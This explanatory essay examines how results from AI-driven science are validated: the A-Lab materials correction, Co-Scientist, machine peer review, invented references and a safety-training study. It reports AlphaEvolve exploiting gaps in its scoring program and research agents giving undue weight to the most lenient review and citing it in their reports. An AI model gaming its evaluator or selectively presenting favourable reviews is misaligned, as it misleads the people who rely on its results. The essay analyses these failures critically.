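Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work with Yan Zeng, replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he accepted that a person could do a better refinement but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. He also provided more data, including, VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports, evidence that the compounds contained the right ingredients. That evidence doesn't answer the objection about disorder, because the ordered and disordered versions contain the same ingredients. A composition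 test also usually gives only the average for a sample that mixes several substances.

In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed the new analysis, which supported 36 of 40 reported successes and left four undecided. These 36 are not the same set as the 36 in the critique. The researchers dropped one further compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake.

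The paper is now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, and it reports a success rate of 36 out of 57, or 63%. The original version stated that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had reported making 52 of the 58 targets. The corrected version acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of them. It counts a synthesis as a success if it produces an ordered or partly disordered version of the target, and notes that many samples contain prominent by-products.

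Experts have now assessed the A-Lab's results in some detail, and the reliability of those results depends heavily on the type of claim. When the team rechecked its claims that a sample contained a material with the target's composition and basic structure, nine out of ten held up, although Leeman and colleagues had doubted many of the fits. Claims about how the atoms are arranged mostly lacked evidence. The claim of novelty did worst, and the team withdrew it. A single accuracy figure for the A-Lab would hide these differences. One could reasonably rely on the lab to supply a particular oxide, but not to compile a list of new materials.

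The share of upheld successes also isn't a false-acceptance rate. To measure the false-acceptance rate, the team would need to test the software on samples known not to contain the predicted compound, such as deliberately disordered materials, and count how often it still reported the ordered target. Null controls for interpretability claims work on the same principle.

*Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a successor, the A-Lab GPSS, which handles materials that react with air and uses language-model agents to design its experiments. Better planning should produce more useful samples, but identifying each sample still depends on how well the laboratory interprets its measurements. Ceder's group has since published software that compares several explanations for the same X-ray pattern, which addresses the critics' main complaint more directly.

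### Hypotheses from a language model

Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, which has no robots, is a set of language-model agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses for people to test. This separates proposing from checking more clearly than the A-Lab did, where the same system made the samples and judged them.

Google DeepMind describes a test by Gary Peltz of Stanford University, who was looking for existing drugs to treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Peltz picked two drugs based on his own reading and decades of experience, and Co-Scientist picked three. In assays with live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and promoted the regeneration of liver cells.

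The laboratory result doesn't depend on who suggested the drug, so it is good evidence that the two drugs have some effect on these cells. It is much weaker evidence that Co-Scientist chooses better than an expert. Five drugs were tested and two worked. If the picks had been handed out at random, both working drugs would have ended up among Co-Scientist's three in

3 / 10 = 30%

of cases, since there are ten ways to choose two drugs from five and three of them fall within that group. A convincing comparison would need many more drugs and several experts. The result also concerns cells in a laboratory, and many drugs that work there fail in patients.

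The other well-known case is a machine-generated explanation of how some superbugs get into new host species, which matched José Penadés's unpublished finding. It proposed that they acquire tails from viruses and use them to enter the new hosts. Penadés was surprised and emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said no.

This works like a single round of a blind test, but the pieces of an unpublished conclusion may already be published. A group that spends most of a decade on a question normally publishes papers along the way, and other groups work on the same bacteria and viruses. Co-Scientist reads the literature to connect such pieces, and the wording of a question can also suggest where to look. So the result supports the claim that Co-Scientist can find a good explanation when most of the parts are in print. It doesn't establish whether Co-Scientist could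 have done so much earlier, when fewer of them were. Researchers could test this by restricting the system to papers from before a chosen date, using a model whose training data also ends there, and moving the date back until the system no longer finds the answer.

The same issue affects the liver drugs. Because the drugs already existed, Co-Scientist may have found published reports that hinted at an effect on scarring. That would make its picks less original, though no less useful to Peltz. Similarly, some of what was new to Adam and the A-Lab was already known to someone.

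Natural-language hypotheses have another drawback, which is that they come with long supporting arguments. Vivek Natarajan, one of the leaders of the Co-Scientist project, told Google DeepMind that one invented claim deep in a report can invalidate all of it, and that finding it may take a scientist with deep expertise. The problem grows quickly with length. Suppose that each claim in a report has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others (an invented figure). Then a report with 40 claims is free of errors with probability

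0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45%.

Natarajan would like models to state their confidence in each part of an argument, as AlphaFold does for each residue. Google DeepMind describes this kind of calibration as an unsolved problem for open-ended reasoning. For now, expert readers must decide which claims to check, and the A-Lab case suggests starting with interpretations and claims of novelty.

### Why laboratories stay slow

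Robots can run many experiments at once, which raises *K*, the checking capacity in Ma's inequality. Adam could set up to 1,000 experiments in a day, but each took about four days because the yeast needed that long. If each round of hypotheses depends on the results of the previous one, a four-day experiment allows about 90 rounds a year, no matter how many robots are running. AlphaProof, by contrast, could learn from a failed proof step almost at once.

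The A-Lab's furnaces impose a similar limit. They warm up slowly to 300 °C, so that certain ingredients have time to react before they evaporate, then heat faster and hold the final temperature for four hours. A sample that needs 1,000 °C spends about seven hours in the furnace before it starts to cool, while the X-ray scan takes eight minutes. The laboratory's four furnaces hold a total of 32 samples, and over the 17 days the laboratory completed an average of 21 recipes a day.

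Some of the speed came from heating samples for only four hours, which lowered their quality. Szymanski and colleagues describe this as a short hold time and expect that longer heating, with regrinding in between, would give purer products. Slow reactions also caused 11 of the 17 clear failures. Purer samples would have made the X-ray patterns easier to interpret, so the short heating probably made the later analysis less certain.

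More careful measurements take longer too. Leeman and colleagues write that distinguishing some ordered compounds from disordered ones would require very precise measurements of peak heights, or neutron diffraction, which can separate elements that look alike to X-rays. Neutrons come from reactors and large accelerators that many research groups share. According to Google DeepMind, many scientists already struggle to get enough time at facilities. The company and others are investing in automated laboratories, which it concedes are expensive, suit only some fields and can't make cells grow faster. Public funding includes $100 million from the US National Science Foundation for a network of such laboratories.

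Checking the interpretation of the data was the slowest part of the A-Lab case. The robots needed 17 days, and the software interpreted each pattern as it came in. Leeman and colleagues submitted their critique about two months after the paper appeared. The correction came almost two years after that, and it required people to refit every pattern by hand and others to review the fits.

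## Peer review and machine review of AI-written papers

Machine-learning experiments run on computers, so a reviewer with the code could often repeat them without a laboratory. Reviewers seldom do this, and judge papers mostly by reading them. Language models now write some of those papers and some of the reviews.

### What a reviewer receives and does

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at yearly conferences, such as NeurIPS and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Authors submit a paper of about nine pages, sometimes with an appendix and code. Several reviewers read it separately, list its strengths and weaknesses, and score it. The authors can reply. An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, then weighs the reviews and recommends a decision.

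ICLR (2026) reports that its 2026 conference received 19,525 valid submissions and accepted 27.4% of them. The 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. Conferences use software to match papers with reviewers, and as submissions have grown, more papers have gone to people who don't know the subject well. Even a good reviewer may have only a few hours for a paper. Reviewers check the argument in the text but normally take the description of the experiments on trust, such as a statement that the team repeated an experiment five times and averaged the results.

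### How often two panels agree

Papers have no answer key, so researchers usually measure human reviewing by checking whether two panels reach the same decision. In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of these papers.

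That sounds low, but a conference rejects most papers, so two committees will often agree by chance. An earlier trial, from 2014, has convenient numbers for showing this. According to NeurIPS (2021), the acceptance rate was 25% and the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. If *a* is the share that each committee accepted and *b* the share that both accepted, the disagreement is

*d* = 2(*a* − *b*).

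Each committee accepted 25% of the papers, and the two disagreed on 25.9%, so about 12% were accepted by both. Each committee therefore accepted about half of the papers that the other had accepted. Committees that picked a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5%. Human panels do better than that, though not by a wide margin. The 2021 trial also found that about half of the accepted papers would change if the process ran again.

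Much of the disagreement concerned borderline papers, where experts can reasonably differ. NeurIPS found that in other cases one committee had noticed a wrong proof, a methodological flaw or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The organisers had planned to accept a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it, unless it had a fatal flaw. They rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, and for two more the committees disagreed about whether the flaw was fatal. A single panel's approval is therefore fairly weak evidence that a paper has no serious errors.

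### The AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built The AI Scientist with researchers at the universities of Oxford and British Columbia. It is a set of language models that carries a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature*, describe how it works:

1. It proposes ideas within a given topic and searches a database of papers, discarding ideas that are too close to published work.
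2. It writes code for an experiment and runs it. If the code crashes, or a model that inspects the graphs finds a problem, the system marks the attempt as buggy and may try to repair it. Otherwise it can refine the attempt further. The attempts form a tree, and the search favours the most promising branches, first to get a working prototype, then to tune it, then for the main experiments and finally for ablations.
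3. It writes the paper from its notes and graphs, and searches the literature for work to cite.
4. An automated reviewer scores the result.

The process takes from several hours to more than 15 hours. To test it, the team submitted three machine-generated papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025 that collects negative results about deep learning. ICLR's leaders and the workshop's organisers had agreed to this. The reviewers knew that a few of the 43 submissions were machine-generated, but not which ones.

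Only one of the three papers scored above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, with scores of 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33. It reported a negative result about a method meant to help networks combine familiar parts in new ways. The team had decided in advance to withdraw any AI-generated paper after review, because the field had not yet settled whether to publish such work. The organisers told the team that they would very probably have accepted the paper. But they never carried out the final assessment that normally follows the reviews, and Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that they could still have rejected it.

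The result is real, but it is modest because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Three papers are too few to show how the system compares with people. If each had the same 70% chance as an average submission, one or none would get in about 22% of the time, so the outcome is consistent with the system being as good as an average author or much weaker.

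The team also filtered the output before any reviewer saw it. It picked the most promising results at each stage and chose the final three papers partly by checking that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, the one check that workshop reviewers could hardly make from the text. Lu and colleagues argue that this filtering only saved money, since the system would have produced the same three papers anyway, along with others. That is true, but a user without such a filter would also receive the others.

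The team then reviewed all three papers and concluded that none met the main conference's standards. In one, the system credited the LSTM, a type of neural network that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, to a 2016 work by Goodfellow. More generally, Lu and colleagues list undeveloped ideas, wrong implementations of the main idea, weak methods, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations as common failures.

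### A machine that predicts decisions

The AI Scientist's reviewer runs on o4-mini, an OpenAI model. It receives the paper as a PDF, with the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines, and produces scores, a list of strengths and weaknesses, and a decision to accept or reject. It reviews each paper five times, and a model acting as area chair then combines the reviews into a final decision.

Lu and colleagues compared the automated reviewer's decisions with ICLR's own. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. A reviewer that rejects everything gets 50%. The automated reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Lu and colleagues also calculated a score of 66% for the human committees in the 2021 NeurIPS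 trial, treating one committee as the reviewer and the other as the conference.

The human panel and the automated reviewer have matching scores but opposite tendencies. The human panel accepted 17% of the papers that the other panel rejected, and rejected 52% of those it accepted. On 2025 papers, the automated reviewer accepted 52% of the rejected papers and rejected 17% of the accepted ones. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical conference that accepted 300 of 1,000 submissions.

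| | Second human panel | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts, of the 300 accepted papers | 144 | 249 |
| Accepts, of the 700 rejected papers | 119 | 364 |
| Total accepted | 263 | 613 |
| Share of these that the conference rejected | 45% | 59% |

The automated reviewer is about as accurate as a human panel by one measure, but far more lenient. That leniency would matter a great deal if someone used the reviewer to screen machine-written papers, which can be submitted in any number. The comparison is rough because, as Lu and colleagues note, the human figures come from different papers at a different conference.

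### Predicting acceptance and finding errors

A conference's decision reflects whether a paper is new, interesting and clear, as well as whether it is correct. A reviewer could learn to predict the decision fairly well from the quality of the writing and the scale of the experiments, without noticing that a central equation is wrong.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, tested how well review systems tell strong papers from weak ones and how well they find errors. For the first test, they paired strong papers with weak ones, as judged by citations, awards or reviewers' scores, and counted how often a system made more comments on the weak paper. For the second, they planted errors in papers from eight fields and counted how many the system found.

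Reviewer3, a commercial product, ranked 80% of the pairs correctly but found only 26.5% of the errors. OpenAIReview, an open-source system, ranked 83% correctly when it ran on GPT-5.5 and found 71.6% of the errors. The two systems recognised weak papers about equally well. Part of the gap in finding errors arises because Reviewer3 gives a short list of priorities instead of every problem it finds, so the test probably underestimates how many errors it can find. But authors, and readers who want to build on a result, need to know about the errors.

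### How many errors machine reviewers find

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 83 papers containing 91 errors that the original authors had admitted, often in a correction or retraction. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, which is now the most widely repeated figure on machine reviewing. Only 6.1% of the errors o3 reported were among those 91.

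*The Verification Bottleneck*, a contribution to ICLR 2026, still gives 21% as the rate for "current AI". Later tests have produced much higher numbers:

- In December 2025, *To Err Is Human* (2025) reported that an AI checker for AI papers found 60.0% of 90 planted mistakes.
- In June 2026, Nguyen and colleagues got 71.6% from their best system, and 83.3% when they pooled the findings of six models.
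- In November 2026, Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93.

Newer models are probably much better at this, but the rise from 21% to 71% overstates the progress. Son and colleagues used real errors, and 27 of the 91 were duplicated or manipulated images, none of which o3 found in four attempts. The later tests used planted errors, whose difficulty depends on who plants them. Litvak's first errors were so basic that the models found nearly all of them, and he had to make them subtler. Nguyen and colleagues used one language model to write the errors and another to filter them, and warn that such errors may be the kind that language models notice most easily. They checked 40 by hand and judged 33 to be real errors.

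Detection rates also vary by type of error. With GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview found 85% of the flaws in experimental design and 83% of the false claims, but only 47% of small changes to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign.

The systems missed seven of Litvak's errors, all of them omissions. In one paper he deleted the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and data exclusion, along with the details of their preregistration, a plan filed before a study begins. Without these, readers can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. None of the systems flagged the deletions. A missing statement is hard to spot because a reviewer has to know what the paper should contain. This kind of omission matters especially in machine-written papers, since an agent can run hundreds of analyses overnight.

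As a rough calculation, suppose that half of a batch of papers contain one serious error each, and that a reviewer passes every sound paper and misses 29% of the errors. By the formula used earlier for proofs, about 22% of the papers that pass will be wrong. If the reviewer misses 7%, as Litvak's pooled systems did, about 7% will be wrong. Both figures assume that someone acts on every correct comment, and there are many comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 on Litvak's ten papers, about 51 per paper. The eleven configurations on his leaderboard made more than 3,600, many of them presumably duplicates.

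Nobody knows how many of those comments were right, because Litvak didn't check the ones that matched no planted error. In *To Err Is Human*, by contrast, human researchers examined 316 mistakes that the AI checker had reported in 60 published papers. They confirmed 263 of them (83.2%) and considered 86 of those substantive. That is good precision. The papers also averaged more than four confirmed mistakes each, which indicates how much human review lets through.

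Neither Litvak nor Nguyen and colleagues gave their altered papers to human reviewers, so we can't tell whether a person would do better or worse than 71%. Given the NeurIPS trials, 71% could well be better than a person would do on errors that a reader can find in the text.

### Two papers judged by the people who knew the question

Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public and gave each question to an AI agent. They then asked the original researchers, who knew the questions better than a typical reviewer would, to grade the agent's paper. Because the findings were unpublished, the agents could not look them up. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when tabular data no longer resembles the data a model was trained on.

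Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, and a separate computing budget. The agents did all the engineering, surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to patch one bug in the software around the agents. They also extended the deadline and asked for a more readable rewrite.

The original researchers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data, dropped them quickly and spent most of the remaining time writing thorough reports of negative results. The second agent tried a handful of signals that might reveal a change in the data, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal would. The researcher who reviewed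 that paper called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

Kirgis and colleagues also gave the agents access to machine reviewers, including one that saw only the finished PDF. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the human experts later made. But it usually gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright, and it listed the fatal problems alongside many small ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When an outside review tool recommended accepting some early drafts, both agents cited that as important context in their final reports.

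The repeated rejections are encouraging, but they don't show that the machine reviewer can tell good research from bad. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A proper test would also include good papers on the same questions, such as the originals.

The sample is only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own preferred answers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team's leading members were already sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and got much the same failures. They plan further runs with newer models, which may do better. The main practical drawback is the expert time required, since grading took days and the method only works when someone has already spent months on the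 same question.

### References to papers that do not exist

Language models sometimes invent references with plausible titles and authors. These are among the few errors in a paper that a machine can find with a simple lookup.

For the 2026 conference, ICLR used software to search for each submission's references in bibliographic databases and on the web. The software often flagged real references, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs and then program chairs therefore checked every flagged reference, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and allowed appeals. It reported "many" such papers but gave no count. In total, it rejected 779 submissions for breaking rules, including rules unrelated to invented references.

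GPTZero scanned 300 submissions and reported that 50 contained invented references. That is one in six, but the sample may not be representative, and GPTZero has a commercial interest in a high number because it sells detection software.

Reviewers don't reliably notice references to nonexistent work. ACL, the main conference on language technology, found such references in more than 100 papers it had already accepted for 2026. Reviewers had caught other cases earlier, but only a final automated check, which people then confirmed, found these. The chairs withdrew the acceptances, and the authors had to resubmit.

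The lookup takes little effort, but it checks only that a cited paper exists, not that it supports the claim. The AI Scientist's mistake about the LSTM would have passed, because Goodfellow's 2016 work is real.

### The case for machine review

The strongest reason to use machine reviewers is that human review is already overloaded. Nguyen and colleagues describe a possible spiral in which too many submissions make reviewing less accurate, acceptance becomes more random, and researchers with weaker papers submit more of them because their chances have improved. Recruiting more reviewers raises *K* in Ma's inequality, but only as fast as people can learn the job, while using a machine reviewer lowers *c*. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 reviewed a paper for about 30 cents. At that price, reviewing every submission to ICLR 2026 would cost around $6,000.

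Machine reviewers may also be more consistent than people, though the evidence differs between older and newer models. Son and colleagues ran each model eight times in 2025 and found that it rarely caught the same errors again. Litvak ran newer models three times on the same papers, and the repeat runs found no additional errors, which suggests that the models were finding largely the same errors each time.

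Human and machine reviewers also tend to comment on different things. Nguyen and colleagues sorted comments from both on 70 papers. Humans wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about novelty and the paper as a whole, while the machine comments concentrated on equations, experiments and individual claims. This suggests having machines list the technical problems and people judge whether the work is worth publishing.

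The AI conference AAAI ran its own AI review system for its 2026 meeting, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the system found planted errors at a rate averaging 21 percentage points above a baseline. Reviewers also use language models without permission. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that detection software estimated that 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML, another large conference, rejected 497 papers because reviewers connected with them had broken its rules on using language models. An official system tested on known errors is probably better than reviewers' untested private use of language models.

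### The case against it

False alarms use up the time that machine review is supposed to save. When Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online, users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. False positives accounted for 38.5% of the disliked comments, and trivial complaints for another 17.3%. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so the votes may not represent the rest. But if a conference forwarded 50 comments per paper, authors and area chairs would have to do a great deal of sorting.

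Machine reviews cost little, which also makes them easy to optimise against. An author or agent can revise a paper until a machine reviewer finds no more faults, or try several reviewers and quote the most favourable review. The agents in Kirgis's experiment gave the most lenient review too much weight without being told to. If developers train a paper-writing system on a machine reviewer's scores, the system will learn to make whatever mistakes the reviewer misses, which is the same problem described in the section on proof checking. A reviewer that accepts half of the papers a conference rejects would be a poor choice for such training.

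Peer review has some protection against careless work because authors have reputations to lose. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a position paper at ICML 2026, argues that peer review assumes others can question and punish contributors, which they can't do with an agent. ICLR's rules address this by holding the human author responsible for whatever a model writes. That works for invented references, which an author could have looked up in minutes, but less well for a long analysis, because checking it could mean doing the work the author delegated.

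The most serious limitation is that machine reviewers, like human ones, cannot check whether a paper's code matches its text if they only read the paper. Son and colleagues excluded errors detectable only with outside data or code, and the later tests planted errors only by changing the paper's text. None of the detection rates therefore covers papers whose text is consistent but whose code does something else. Wrong implementations are among the common failures of The AI Scientist, and its makers checked the code for them before submitting anything. Finding them in other people's papers requires running the code as well as reading the report.

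## Which kinds of validation kept pace with the machines

Mathematicians can accept a Lean proof within days of a machine writing it, and biologists use AlphaFold's predictions without waiting for anyone to check each one. Results from robot laboratories and AI-written papers take much longer to validate. The table shows the answers to the five questions for each field, using the A-Lab as the example of a robot laboratory.

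| | Lean proofs | AlphaFold predictions | A-Lab materials | AI-written papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the check cover? | Whether the proof proves the formal statement | The method's accuracy on hidden structures (101 targets in 2024), plus a confidence score for each residue | Whether the X-ray pattern fits the target compound | The text, rarely the code |
| Who or what checks? | The kernel | Independent assessors for the method, AlphaFold itself for each prediction | The laboratory's own software, then outside chemists | Human reviewers, language models or both |
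| What does a check cost? | A fraction of a second for a short theorem, about a day for 17 million lines | Months for an experimental structure, almost nothing for a confidence score | Eight minutes for a scan, about two years for the published correction | A few hours of a reviewer's time, or about 30 cents for a machine review |
| How often do wrong results pass? | Almost never | 10% of residues with a pLDDT above 90 were more than 2 Å off | Unmeasured; the team's own recheck supported 36 of 40 successes | One machine reviewer accepted 52% of the papers a conference had rejected |
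| What is left for people? | Whether the statement matches the intended claim | Whether the likely errors matter for the purpose | How the atoms are arranged, and whether the compound is new | Novelty, importance, and whether the code does what the text describes |

The figures in the fourth row measure different things. The kernel's figure is a false-acceptance rate, whereas AlphaFold's 10% is the share of errors among accepted residues, which also depends on how often the producer is right.

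### How strict a check has to be

Suppose that a share *p* of all candidates is right, and that a check passes right ones at rate *r* and wrong ones at rate *d*. Then the share of accepted results that are right is

*pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*d*].

This is the earlier calculation about referees and proofs, except that it counts correct results and allows for the check rejecting some of them.

Take 1,000 candidates with *p* = 10% and *r* = 90%. There are 100 right candidates, and the check passes 90 of them. The number of wrong ones that pass depends on *d*:

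- If *d* is 0.1%, about one of the 900 wrong candidates passes, and 99% of the accepted results are right.
- If *d* is 10%, 90 pass, and 50% are right.
- If *d* is 30%, 270 pass, and 25% are right.

The rate at which a check passes right candidates has much less effect on how reliable the accepted results are. If the strictest of these checks passed only 45 of the 100 right candidates, 98% of the accepted results would still be right, though the other 55 right candidates would be lost.

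If we treat the conference's decisions as correct, The AI Scientist's machine reviewer passes 83% of good papers (*r*) and 52% of bad ones (*d*). When 10% of all papers are good (*p*), about 15% of the papers it passes would be good, which is hardly better than the 10% we would get by picking papers at random. A second human panel, which passes 48% of good papers and 17% of bad ones, would reach 24%.

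AlphaFold's users get reliable results in a different way, because most of its predictions are right before any filtering. In the comparison with 102 crystal structures, about 87% of all residues were within 2 Å of their deposited positions. A pLDDT cut-off of 90 accepted about 89% of these and 66% of the rest. This is a very loose check, but 90% of the accepted residues were right. If only 10% of all residues had been right, only 13% of the accepted ones would have been right at the same pass rates.

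A field can rely on accepted results if the check is strict, as in Lean, or if the method producing them is nearly always right and someone has measured this, as CASP did for AlphaFold. The second arrangement is more fragile because a loose check can't make up for a drop in accuracy, such as AlphaFold's on antibodies bound to their targets.

### When accepted errors feed later work

These calculations keep *p* fixed, but it changes when a system learns from its accepted results. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses this process mathematically. In its model, a system generates candidates, a verifier accepts some of them, and the system adds these to its collection, trains on the collection and starts again.

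At any point, the output consists of right results that are new (a share *M*), right results that the system already has, and wrong results (a share *U*). Repeats add nothing to the collection, so the share of new additions that are wrong is roughly

*dU* / (*rM* + *dU*).

Without repeats, *M* is *p* and *U* is 1 − *p*, and this is simply one minus the previous formula.

The system tends to find the easy results first, so *M*, the share of its output that is new and right, shrinks over time. Suppose that the verifier passes 90% of right results and 1% of wrong ones, and that half of the output is always wrong (these numbers are invented). When *M* is 10%, about 5% of the additions are wrong. When *M* falls to 1%, 36% are wrong, and at 0.1%, 85% are wrong, although the verifier has not changed. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. To keep the wrong share at 10%, *d*,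 the share of wrong results that the verifier passes, would have to be 2% at first, then 0.2%, then 0.02%.

Accepted errors also affect what the system generates next. In the simplest version of the model, each round of training multiplies, by at least a constant factor, the odds of producing an accepted item rather than one the system has not yet found. If that factor is 1.1, fifty rounds multiply the odds by about 117. A wrong result that gets through once can keep coming back, while some right results become so unlikely that the system may never find them. Developers can bound this distortion by pulling each new version of the system back towards a fixed starting point, but the wrong results stay in the collection.

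False rejections do less damage than false acceptances. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that a system can eventually find every correct result in a finite domain even if its verifier often rejects correct ones. The proof assumes that the verifier never accepts a wrong result, that the system keeps what it finds, and that every correct result not yet found keeps a sufficient chance of turning up.

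The number of candidates to check also grows. If a few results are easy to reach and a long tail is hard, the number of candidates needed for *D* discoveries grows like *D* to some power above 1. With a power of 1.5, ten times as many discoveries require about 32 times as many candidates, all of which must be checked. Where checking a candidate takes far more resources than generating one, the rate of discovery depends almost entirely on how many candidates can be checked.

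This is a theoretical model with no supporting measurements. It treats discoveries as separate items, greatly simplifies training, and leaves out correlated verifier errors, which could make the problem worse. Scientific fields don't retrain this way, but researchers build on published results and language models learn from them, so a slower version of the same loop probably exists. In AlphaProof's training loop, *d* was close to zero, so the trap hardly applied.

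### Letting a program score the research

Some research produces an object that a program can score, but no formal proof. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built for this situation, on 67 mathematical problems.

For each problem, a person writes an evaluator, a program that scores any proposed object. A language model then writes many variants of a search program. Each variant gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it can. The highest-scoring programs become the starting point for the next variants.

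One of the problems concerns Kakeya sets in a three-dimensional grid with *n* points along each side, where *n* is a prime number and lines that leave one side re-enter on the opposite side. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. If *n* is 5, the grid has 125 points and 31 directions. A program can check a set, however AlphaEvolve found it, by looking for a full line of five points in each direction and then counting the points in the set.

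AlphaEvolve found a construction for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It uses

*n*³/4 + 7*n*²/8 − 1/8

points, or 53 when *n* is 5, a slight improvement on the best bound known before. Across the 67 problems, it matched the best known results in most cases, improved on several and fell short on others. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours. On one of the easier problems, a cheap language model beat the published bound for a few dollars.

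The check proves little beyond the validity of the object itself. A valid set of 53 points proves that 53 are enough, but not that 52 are too few. Testing a formula on many primes doesn't prove it for all primes. For a three-dimensional construction, the team used Deep Think, a Google DeepMind reasoning system, to write a general proof and AlphaProof to formalize it in Lean. The proofs for four and five dimensions were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

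Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit gaps in the evaluator, for example where a condition should hold everywhere but the program tested it only at separate points. If a function must never be negative, a long search may find one that dips below zero between those points. The search raises *d* in the formula by concentrating on wrong candidates that pass. A person therefore has to design the evaluator carefully, and AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem.

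Scoring works less well when the score only predicts the result people care about. Google DeepMind describes AlphaEvolve's best-scoring materials as leads, because someone still has to make each material and measure it.

### Automated researchers and alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, used program scoring in AI safety, where the score is also a stand-in. It covers ten ways language models misbehave, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to retrain a small open model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on a single processor, and the agents could see one another's results and code.

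A separate evaluator scored every retrained model on three to five public benchmarks. If the original model scores *b* and a perfect score is 1, a method that raises the score to *s* closes this share of the gap:

(*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

The evaluator combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third gets 32%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 55%. This stopped agents from winning by improving on only some of the benchmarks. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

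The team kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents to check whether the improvements were real. It also tested the best methods on models up to 4.7 times as large, and with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

The top method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the selected methods did better in almost all of the Petri tests. Anthropic reports that they closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over to others, so several sources of evidence mattered.

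The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Anthropic pays its human researchers $150 an hour.

This is weak evidence that the agents are better researchers, and Anthropic doesn't treat it as a direct comparison. The people submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best. For three of the failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities. A second attempt might have fixed that. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the winning score. If all the methods were equally good and the noise followed a bell curve, the winning score would be about 2.6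 standard deviations too high on average.

For deception, Anthropic gives 85% for the agents and 20% for the researchers. The first figure is the average of the agents' best results over several runs, and the second is the average of six human ideas, good and bad. Anthropic says the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human idea, which is a much smaller advantage.

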